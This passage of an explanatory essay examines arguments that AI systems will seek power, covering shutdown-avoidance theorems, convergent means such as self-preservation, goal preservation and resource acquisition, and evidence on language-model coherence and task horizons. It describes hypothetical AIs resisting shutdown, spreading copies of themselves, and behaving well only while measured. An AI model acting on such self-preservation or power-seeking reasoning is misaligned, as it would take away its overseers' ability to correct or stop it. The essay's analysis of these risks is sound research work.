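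An AI may be able to do lasting damage without having a lasting goal. One reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagined an AI that gets all its goals from its instructions. A typo in one copy's instructions makes it want paperclips, and it breaks into other computers and gives the same instructions to many more copies of itself. In another example from the same reader, an AI that cares only about its current task spends the first half of the task building a second AI, which continues after the task ends. Both examples assume a very capable AI and very poor security, but neither requires the AI to want the same thing from one task to the next.

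An aim that an AI picks up in one task can also carry over to the next if developers let it keep notes from earlier work or continue learning after its release. Another reader therefore recommended short tasks with a clear end, and no access to the AI's own earlier thoughts. But the argument from difficulty is about long tasks. If an AI spends ten years developing a new source of energy, that is all one task, and during those years it makes little practical difference whether the AI's goal came from the request or existed before it.

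## Which means are useful for almost any goal

The claim's fourth premise is that an AI that pursues results in the world, even if only while a job lasts, has reason to seek convergent means, which are things that help bring about nearly any outcome. Omohundro and Bostrom each listed such means, and others have since tried to prove the lists right, with more success for some items than for others.

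### The lists

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow reports that Omohundro and Bostrom both expected an intelligent agent to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. Bostrom also expected it to seek better technology.

Suppose two AIs both breed drought-resistant wheat for a farm ministry but have different goals. One wants farmers to get through dry years, as the ministry does. The other's training went wrong, and it wants there to be as many grains of wheat as possible.

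- Self-preservation: neither AI can breed wheat after someone deletes it.
- Goal preservation: if someone rewrote either AI to care only about barley, it would stop working on wheat, which is a loss by the standards it has now.
- Cognitive enhancement: an AI that forecasts better wastes fewer growing seasons on crosses that fail.
- Technology: faster gene sequencing helps to find plants that survive drought, and also plants that produce more grains.
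- Resources: both AIs could use more land, water, money and computing power.

These reasons may last longer for one AI than for the other. If the ministry has a better AI ready to take over, the aligned AI has no reason to survive, since farmers will do better without it. The other AI still has a reason to survive, unless its successor also wants as many grains as possible. If the ministry decides that farmers need barley after all, the aligned AI may welcome a change to its instructions.

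Gallow also distinguishes between what it would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because trying takes years and usually fails. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first, because that would delay the milk. Predictions about what AI will do depend on what is rational to pursue, so they have to consider how long a means would take to acquire, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and what the agent could do instead.

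### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this reasoning into a theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. These have a finite number of states, like the positions in a board game. In each state the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90 per cent as much.

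Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from then on. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step.

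Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

A small case shows why options matter. An AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows its goals, so the utilities of the four outcomes are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on:

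P(staying on is best) = 3/4

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the four utilities are 9, 5, 4 and 1, which can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of these, and another outcome gets it in the remaining 18. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its utility with that of any of the three other outcomes produces a goal that favours staying on. With 99 outcomes open to an AI that stays on, the probability that staying on is best would be 99 per cent.

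Turner and colleagues apply this kind of trade to much larger environments. Suppose action A can lead to every future that action B can, differing only in how the states are labelled, and to others as well. Take any reward function and consider all the ways of redistributing its rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, at least as many of these favour A as favour B. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

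Their result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For most redistributions of any reward function, such an agent avoids staying forever in any one particular state, provided there are at least two others it could stay in. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a move towards a ghost may end the game, while other moves leave thousands of ways to go on. Staying alive is therefore best for most possible reward functions for the game, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

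The option that gives the agent the most power is sometimes a detour, so the theorem isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's small environments, going north has a power of 3/4 because three final states remain open, while going north-east has a power of 2/3 because only two do. But the agent can reach those two by either route, and north-east is more direct. For random rewards, north-east is the better move two times out of three.

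Real agents also don't always find the best policy. Someone who buys a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to what an agent knows how to do. Suppose there are five final states with random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. If it learns how to reach three of the states, its power rises to 3/4, and if it learns how to reach all five, it rises to 5/6. This gives some formal support to the idea that cognitive enhancement is at least worth having.

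Turner later extended the theory to many agents that are far from perfect, such as ones that think of a few plans at random and choose the best. The extended theory applies when changing an agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. If more outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most goals will direct the agent towards staying on.

### From random goals to trained ones

The figure of 3/4 assumes that nobody knows anything about the AI's goals, but developers choose what to train an AI to do. Suppose the four utilities start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and training then adds 0.5 to the utility of shutting down when asked. The probability that staying on is best falls from 75 per cent to 27 per cent. If training adds 1, the probability falls to zero.

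Suppose instead that the developers train the AI to finish a task, which it can do only if it stays on. If this training adds 0.5 to the value of one of the three outcomes that require staying on, the probability that staying on is best rises to 91 per cent. So training can change this probability a lot in either direction. Training for success at long tasks will tend to raise it unless developers also train the AI to accept interruptions.

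Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the counting argument with an example about people. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Exchanging the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If he added blackmail and murder to the options, most redistributions of his values would favour a crime, but his chance of being a criminal would stay the same.

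A count of possible goals seems to give a probability only if the goals are about equally likely, and developers don't train an AI by choosing its goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

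The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If shutdown in the small case led to nine dream states instead of one outcome, staying on would be best with a probability of only 3/12. Either developers could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a clever AI would see that the dream states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

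The second answer is surely better. An AI whose goal is to produce wheat has no preference about which sheep it counts, but it may strongly prefer one way of staying on to another if that way produces twice the harvest. Convergence therefore depends on whether an AI's goals are about things it can affect only while it is running. Most useful jobs meet this condition, though this is an assumption about goals and doesn't follow from the theorem.

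Turner makes a similar point about coherence. Preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to a utility function, and relabelling the outcomes in one relabels them in the other. So wherever most utility functions favour staying on, most coherent preferences do too, and learning that an AI has coherent preferences about outcomes is some evidence that it would rather stay on. But if its preferences are about complete histories of its own actions and observations, coherence is no evidence that it would. Every sequence of actions then counts as a separate outcome, and no first move leaves more sequences open than another, which is why the twitching robot has no use for power.

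He has also taken up a suggestion that uses a strategy game to explain why resources matter so much. Players create and destroy units and buildings all the time, but what a player can do much later depends mainly on a few quantities, such as how much gold she has. So players who care about the distant future will compete for the same few things, even if they want completely different futures.

### Gallow's three biases

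Gallow tests Bostrom's list on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, who chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Her desires are random and can be about anything, including her own actions. Before she faces a decision, we have no reason to think she will like one possible world more than another, and we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes others.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. This is true even if one act gives her a fortune, because she is as likely to dislike the world in which she took the money as to like it. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row.

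The simplest bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose there are four prizes and Sia can take only one. One prize is available today, and she can have one of the others only if she waits. Today's prize is the best of the four with a probability of 1/4, so all else equal she will wait with a probability of 3/4. The shutdown case has the same structure, with shutdown in the place of today's prize.

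She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between a and b, and a change to her desires would make her choose a. If she accepts the change, she gets one world, in which she has new desires and chooses a. If she refuses it, she keeps her current desires and can choose between two worlds, one with a and one with b. If the values of the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that the best one is among those two is 2/3.

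The remaining bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. If an act could lead to four equally likely worlds, the spread of its expected utility is half that of an act whose result is certain. Acts whose results are certain are therefore more often the best and more often the worst. In an example with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38 per cent of the time, and the other two 33 and 29 per cent of the time. The bias counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't be sure what she would do with a better mind.

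Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. He also warns that an outcome may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but she probably won't say either. It is also unclear whether a world without humans would offer Sia, his hypothetical AI, more choices, because other agents keep forcing her to make decisions.

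His most surprising example is a game in which Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If Sia can commit herself to a plan, she will probably play, because most possible plans begin with playing. So a bias towards more choices is different from a bias towards survival.

However, the result depends on how much detail Sia's desires can cover. She may happen to like stopping safely after five rounds far more than stopping safely after one. For an AI that only wanted wheat, the two would differ only in the risk of dying, so it would stop at once. Gallow lets Sia care about such things because an AI calculating the digits of π might dislike taking a break to gather resources. But independent desires about every detail of what happens are very unlike the goals that people try to give an AI. Developers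 usually reward results, and an AI that cares mainly about results has more use for survival and resources than Sia does.

### What power can and cannot predict

Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes, a definition that doesn't involve counting outcomes. He assumes little about the agent's goals except that it cares about something and that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants.

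Suppose position X offers every lottery that position Y offers, and some others. An expected utility maximiser with unknown goals is more likely to choose X than Y, because it can do whatever it would have done in Y and may prefer one of the extra lotteries. If X also lets it improve on every lottery in Y by shifting a little probability from any outcome to any other, it is certain to choose X. More money or computing power can come close to meeting this second condition, since either raises an agent's chance of success at whatever it tries.

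This supports several items on the lists. An AI that stays on could do nothing, and the world would then go on roughly as if the AI were off. So staying on offers nearly everything that shutdown offers, and more. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. This argument doesn't depend on how many states there are, so adding dream states doesn't affect it. But it does assume that the world would treat an idle AI like one that had been shut down. If operators find that an AI has blocked its off switch and try to destroy the AI, staying on may no longer offer what shutdown did.

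Most real choices also give up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that some of these can't be ranked by power in any way that predicts what an unknown agent will do. His proof can be put in terms of a committee with four candidates for a job, where one member can choose between a veto and an endorsement. The veto lets her rule out one candidate, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each, while the endorsement lets her give one candidate a chance of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

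If she thinks that three candidates are excellent and one is terrible, she should choose the veto. With utilities of 1 for excellent and 0 for terrible, the veto has an expected utility of 1, against 5/6 for the endorsement. If she thinks that one candidate is excellent and three are terrible, she should choose the endorsement, which has an expected utility of 1/2, against 1/3 for the veto. So nobody can predict which power she will want without knowing how many of the candidates she likes.

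Convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and many would accept large sacrifices or risks to reach it. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive. In a world of many strong rivals, though, pursuing power is dangerous and rules out other things, such as a quiet life, so convergence predicts much less. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI far more capable than everyone around it, which is also the case people worry about most.

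Tarsney adds that power for one agent need not mean less for another. If a group of friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's. The two wheat-breeding AIs differ in this way. The aligned one could gain a lot of influence without taking any from the ministry, as long as it would use it as the ministry wished.

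### From usefulness to catastrophe

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Usefulness: some things would help with a wide range of goals.
2. Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power.

The theorem and the lists mostly support the claim that certain means are useful for many goals, and sometimes the claim that agents will pursue those means. Predictions of disaster also require that agents pursue them in catastrophic ways, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established. Most people wouldn't want to rule the world. Thorstad himself has many uses for money and hopes to be paid every month, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare,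 fairness and the rule of law.

He accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, but a small degree may not matter. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. An AI willing to disempower humanity would have to care far too little about that outcome, or care so much about something else that the outcome no longer mattered to it. The AI that wants as many grains of wheat as possible could be an example, since it could always use another field.

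The comparison with people shows that an agent can have a strong incentive and not act on it, but it is weaker evidence that AI will show the same restraint. Most people have never had a realistic chance of ruling the world, so their lack of interest is poor evidence of what they would do if they had one. Some of the people who do gain great power are hard to remove. Human restraint also depends on the social instincts that Byrnes described, which an AI may lack. And a society can survive a few bank robbers because everyone else opposes them, but if a company runs a million copies of one model, all of them will share any fault in its values.

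But AI also differs from people in reassuring ways. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations before they release it, and can retrain it if they dislike what they see. The model has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Thorstad relies on this when he discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It rejected the plan to give people tumours and offered sensible moral reasons.

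The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, and early arguments about AI risk often assumed that this kind of understanding would be hard to achieve. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if the plan were available and it was under pressure to succeed, just as a con artist may be able to explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Tests in which AI systems have interfered with their own shutdown are more relevant, because they measure what a system does.

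Thorstad also notes that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require. One AI learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, but it was a very simple system. He is right, but this would be so even if the danger were real, because no AI has yet been able to disempower humanity. His argument leaves catastrophic pursuit unproven, which is all he claims, but it doesn't give much reason to think that AI will show restraint without being trained to.

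### Goals that weaken the incentive

Some goals give an AI much less reason to seek power, most obviously those with a short horizon. In the setting of Turner and colleagues, an agent with a discount rate of zero cares only about the reward for the next state. It gains nothing from having more options after that, so if rewards are random, it is equally likely to choose the route with many options or the one with few.

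An AI also needs time to benefit from gaining power. Suppose an AI has T hours for a job and could spend the first hour getting access to a second computer, which would double its speed. It would then do the equivalent of 2 × (T − 1) hours of work instead of T, which is more only if T is greater than two. An AI that cares only about the next hour would not seek access to the second computer. However, transformative AI is supposed to be most useful for long tasks, so short horizons help only if people can divide the work into short pieces and supervise each one.

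Bounded tasks are similar but less dependable. The agent fetching the milk has no reason to seek great power, because doing so would delay the milk. But if it only wanted the highest possible *probability* that the milk would arrive, it could always do a little more. It could buy a second carton in case it dropped the first, then guard the route, then guard against anyone who might switch it off on the way. An AI that cared about nothing else would do all of this to raise the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Even a modest concern for the time and resources it used would make it stop much earlier. Telling an AI to settle for a plan that is good enough may not solve the problem by itself, since Turner's later results also apply to some agents that do this.

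Rules about conduct, by contrast, can leave the incentive in place and still stop the AI from acting on it. Tarsney accepts that if an agent can be averse to seeking power, no goal is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if nobody knows anything about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a liking for it, so agents would still choose power more often than not. This seems reasonable for unknown agents, but developers who want an AI that accepts shutdown won't leave its preferences to chance. In the case with four outcomes, an aversion to resisting shutdown worth 0.5 has the same effect as adding 0.5 to the value of shutdown, and reduces the chance that the agent resists from 75 per cent to 27 per cent.

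Like a rule requiring harmlessness, a rule against theft has to be about the AI's own conduct, because an AI that wanted to minimize theft everywhere would find a police force useful.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on power-seeking AI, has considered motives that are closer to virtues. An honest person doesn't usually tell a lie today to prevent two lies tomorrow. If an AI is honest in the same way, its honesty gives it no reason to gather power. But a compassionate AI might decide that it could save more patients if it ran the hospital, so it would also need some respect for other people's right to decide who runs it.

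Byrnes has argued that an AI can combine preferences about the future with preferences about other things, such as whether people stay in control along the way. On this view, an AI could want to cure a disease and also want its supervisors to be able to stop it at any point. Keeping the two in balance is difficult. If the wish for a cure becomes much stronger as training rewards more ambitious results, the AI may begin to treat its supervisors as another obstacle.

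Following instructions is perhaps the most practical example of such a preference. If an AI's strongest motive is to do what its user has asked, an order to stop removes its reason to continue. It will still find money and computing power useful while it works, and may ask for them. The danger returns if it instead wants a good record of following instructions, because it could improve that record by persuading people to give it easier instructions.

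### Does "aligned or not" survive?

Survival, resources and information are useful to almost any AI with a long task to carry out in the world, whether or not its goals are good. There are exceptions, such as an aligned AI whose own survival may not help because its successor would do the job better, but they don't much affect the general point.

The phrase is true of pursuit only for some kinds of alignment. An AI could share the ministry's hopes for farmers and still resist shutdown if it thought the ministry was about to ruin the harvest by mistake. An AI that also cared about the ministry's right to decide would say that it disagreed and then let the ministry switch it off. Both AIs might count as aligned, since both want good things for the farmers.

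An AI that would permanently disempower humanity to get what it wants isn't aligned in any ordinary sense, so it is wrong to say that AIs will pursue useful means to the point of catastrophe "aligned or not". The prediction can apply only to AIs whose training failed to give them enough concern for human control. Such an AI might behave just like an aligned one while it is weak. If both are given the job of breeding wheat, both will ask for more land and accept the ministry's refusal, because neither could take the land by force.

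## Are AI systems becoming more coherent?

If more capable systems tend to become coherent consequentialists, language models, which have improved enormously since 2023, might already show some sign of it. Researchers have looked for this using several measures, any of which can rise while another falls. Error consistency is how often a model makes the same mistake when a question is repeated. Preference coherence is how well a single set of utilities fits the model's choices. Researchers also measure how long a task a model can finish, as a sign of how steadily it pursues a goal.

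### Do models fail the same way each time?

The idea that smarter systems might be *less* coherent comes from the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who published a small survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, in 2023. He noted that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they keep changing their goals and sabotaging themselves. For the survey, volunteers listed 60 organisms, famous people, organisations and machine learning models. Five scientists ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machines alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

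The scientists mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains what something does and how far that thing avoids undermining itself. A large hospital treats patients, trains nurses and runs a car park, so it might do badly on the first criterion but well on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that people may call a clever animal incoherent because they don't understand what it is doing. A system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. If its ability doubles while the share it uses consistently falls from 80 to 60 per cent, it still gets 50 per cent more done.

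Sohl-Dickstein and others later tested the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its separate attempts differ from that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

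Suppose a programming agent tries to fix a bug 30 times, and its code passes a certain test 27 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.9. Its error of 0.1 is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 90 per cent. An agent that passes only 3 times has an error of 0.9, a squared bias of 0.81 and the same variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 10 per cent. With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, as long as the agent fails at least once. This illustrates the main criticism of the measure, which is that a system can score as highly incoherent because it hardly ever fails.

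In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

#### Longer reasoning

On every test, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. But models also reason for longer when a question is hard, so the result might only reflect difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half.

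One critic suggested another explanation, that a short line of reasoning may make only one or two of the answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can end at any of them. Someone asked which of four cities is furthest north might quickly narrow it down to two, but after ten minutes of half-remembered geography she could talk herself into any of the four. The pattern would then come from the question rather than the model. A model's mistakes on long problems would still be hard to predict, which is what matters to its users.

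The programming example suggests that the result does not follow trivially from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, contrary to what another reader thought. When the pass rate falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the agent makes far more mistakes but its error-incoherence goes down. The measure rises on hard tasks only if the extra mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

The result matters for premise two, which says that reaching a hard result reliably takes steering. Hägele and colleagues expect random errors to accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. They found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduces the variance in proportion to the number averaged, so averaging ten cuts it to about a tenth. But averaging doesn't work for actions that can only be taken once, such as demolishing a building. An AI that works in the world for months would need to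 notice and repair its own mistakes, as premise two predicts.

#### Larger models

The results by model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points to Google's Gemma 3 models, whose errors became more consistent as the models grew on four of the five groups of questions. It argues that the abstract of Hägele and colleagues' paper emphasises the exceptions.

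One of those exceptions is an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. The critique argues that the smaller models had a large bias because they lacked skill, not because they had a different target. A beginner at archery may put every arrow to the left of the target without aiming left.

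#### From errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The measurements seem to provide only weak support for this prediction. All the main tests had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind these tasks matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that where developers specify an objective badly, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. If a company trains an AI to maximise the number of complaints it closes, a more capable AI will be better at closing complaints, including ones it hasn't resolved. The experiments weren't designed to detect this kind of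 error.

Researchers and critics also disagree about how an AI that feigns good behaviour would appear in these measurements. Replying to a critic, one of the researchers argued that it would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something that nobody wanted. The critic expected it to look "incoherent" but friendly for as long as people were measuring it. They could both be right at different times, since an AI that knows when it is being measured might make only ordinary errors then and show the consistent pattern the rest of the time.

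Variation isn't always a mistake, either. Another reader noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so a measure that compares her separate hands could make her skill look like noise.

The researchers conceded part of this in their replies. One, who had already agreed that the word "coherence" misled people, also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. Another apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the paper, arguing that the mixture of bias and variance in models' errors is worth measuring because AI companies try to reduce total error, not to change the mixture. This researcher also expects measured trends to be better than thought experiments at predicting how highly capable AI will fail.

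The latest version of *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in most places. An earlier abstract, for the ICLR machine learning conference, said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the latest abstract says that their *failures* do. The latest version keeps the prediction about industrial accidents. Error-incoherence is a narrower measure but may still be too broad. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that it combines failures with different causes and remedies.

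### Do models have consistent preferences?

Error consistency says little about whether a model's choices fit a utility function, which is what most defenders of the claim mean by coherence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they varied the order of the two options. They then looked for the utilities that best predicted the answers:

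P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance from one occasion to another, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

More capable models fitted this formula better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. Choosing at random between each pair of outcomes would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, the probability of circular preferences was below 1 per cent.

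Mazeika and colleagues also tested uncertain outcomes. An expected utility maximiser should give an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing a utility exactly halfway between those of the two outcomes. Larger models came closer to this, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with an election that several candidates might win. When asked open questions, such as which museum painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

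Some of the results bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences, as expected from the argument for goal preservation. They also tended to assign low utility to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with model size. Mazeika and colleagues say these results don't mean that current models actively resist changes to their values.

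#### Unstable answers

Critics soon found that single answers could be very unstable. One reported that GPT-4o-mini chose to save a life with a probability of 99.999 per cent when the options were in one order, but not when they were swapped. Averaging over both orders hides this instability. If a model always picks the option listed first, the average is 50 per cent, and the formula treats it as indifferent between the two.

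Defenders answered that the order of the options is another source of variation, which the formula allows for. This seems reasonable as long as order doesn't override strong preferences, and the rarity of circular preferences suggests that it doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and inserted long software logs before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. So a model's overall ranking appears to be more stable than its answer to any one question. But a model that gives opposite answers with complete confidence, depending on which option comes first, does not seem merely indifferent between them.

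It is also unclear how the models interpreted the choice. The prompt describes each option as an observation about the state of the world, so a model might pick whichever would be better news. Doctors save lives every day, so hearing that they saved another may change little, whereas an unexpected gift of money is a pleasant surprise. A model could prefer to hear about the money without valuing money above a life.

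The answers also depend on how long the model thinks. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to a comment on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a later essay about tests of this kind, Mazeika has since said that such rates are much closer to one-to-one when models reason before they answer. An AI running a long project would presumably reason before making important decisions, so its quick answers may be a poor guide to what it would do.

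#### From answers to actions

The central result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that hadn't been used to fit them, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and topic. But these preferences did not act as incentives in experiments on the models' behaviour.

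Other researchers have found a similar gap. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes work by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to get them to work harder and found no reliable effect. It also cites a study of both what models choose and what they say they prefer, which found only moderate coherence.

Some of this could have causes other than incoherence. A language model has no use for a kayak and no reason to believe that anyone will give it one, so it might not work harder for one even if it ranks that reward highly. It may also already be working as hard as it can. But premise three is about what a system does, and the evidence that models give coherent answers to questions about outcomes is much stronger than the evidence that they act in line with those answers.

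Expected utility requires more than a consistent ranking, because the sizes of the differences between options also matter. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay. If someone would pay 12 dollars for a mug and 5 for a pen, she should want 7 dollars to accept the pen in place of the mug. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. This is a fault in the models' judgement of other people's preferences, but it may not extend to their own.

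### Can models keep going for longer?

The clearest trend is in the length of tasks that models can finish. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly programming and other computer work, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model may take far less time than the person did.

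METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent. As an illustration, let k be 1. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours, and it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. The claim about transformative AI concerns results that a system achieves *reliably*, so the higher thresholds are more relevant to it.

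*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the 50 per cent time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

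METR's January table implies that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its analysis in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates suggest a doubling time of roughly four months, and at that rate a 20 per cent fall equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction makes little difference to the overall picture. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), so the growth extends to tasks that models finish 80 per cent of the time.

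METR says that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails. When a model can do nearly everything in the set, a few results on the longest tasks determine the estimate, and one lucky success can move it by hours. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust.

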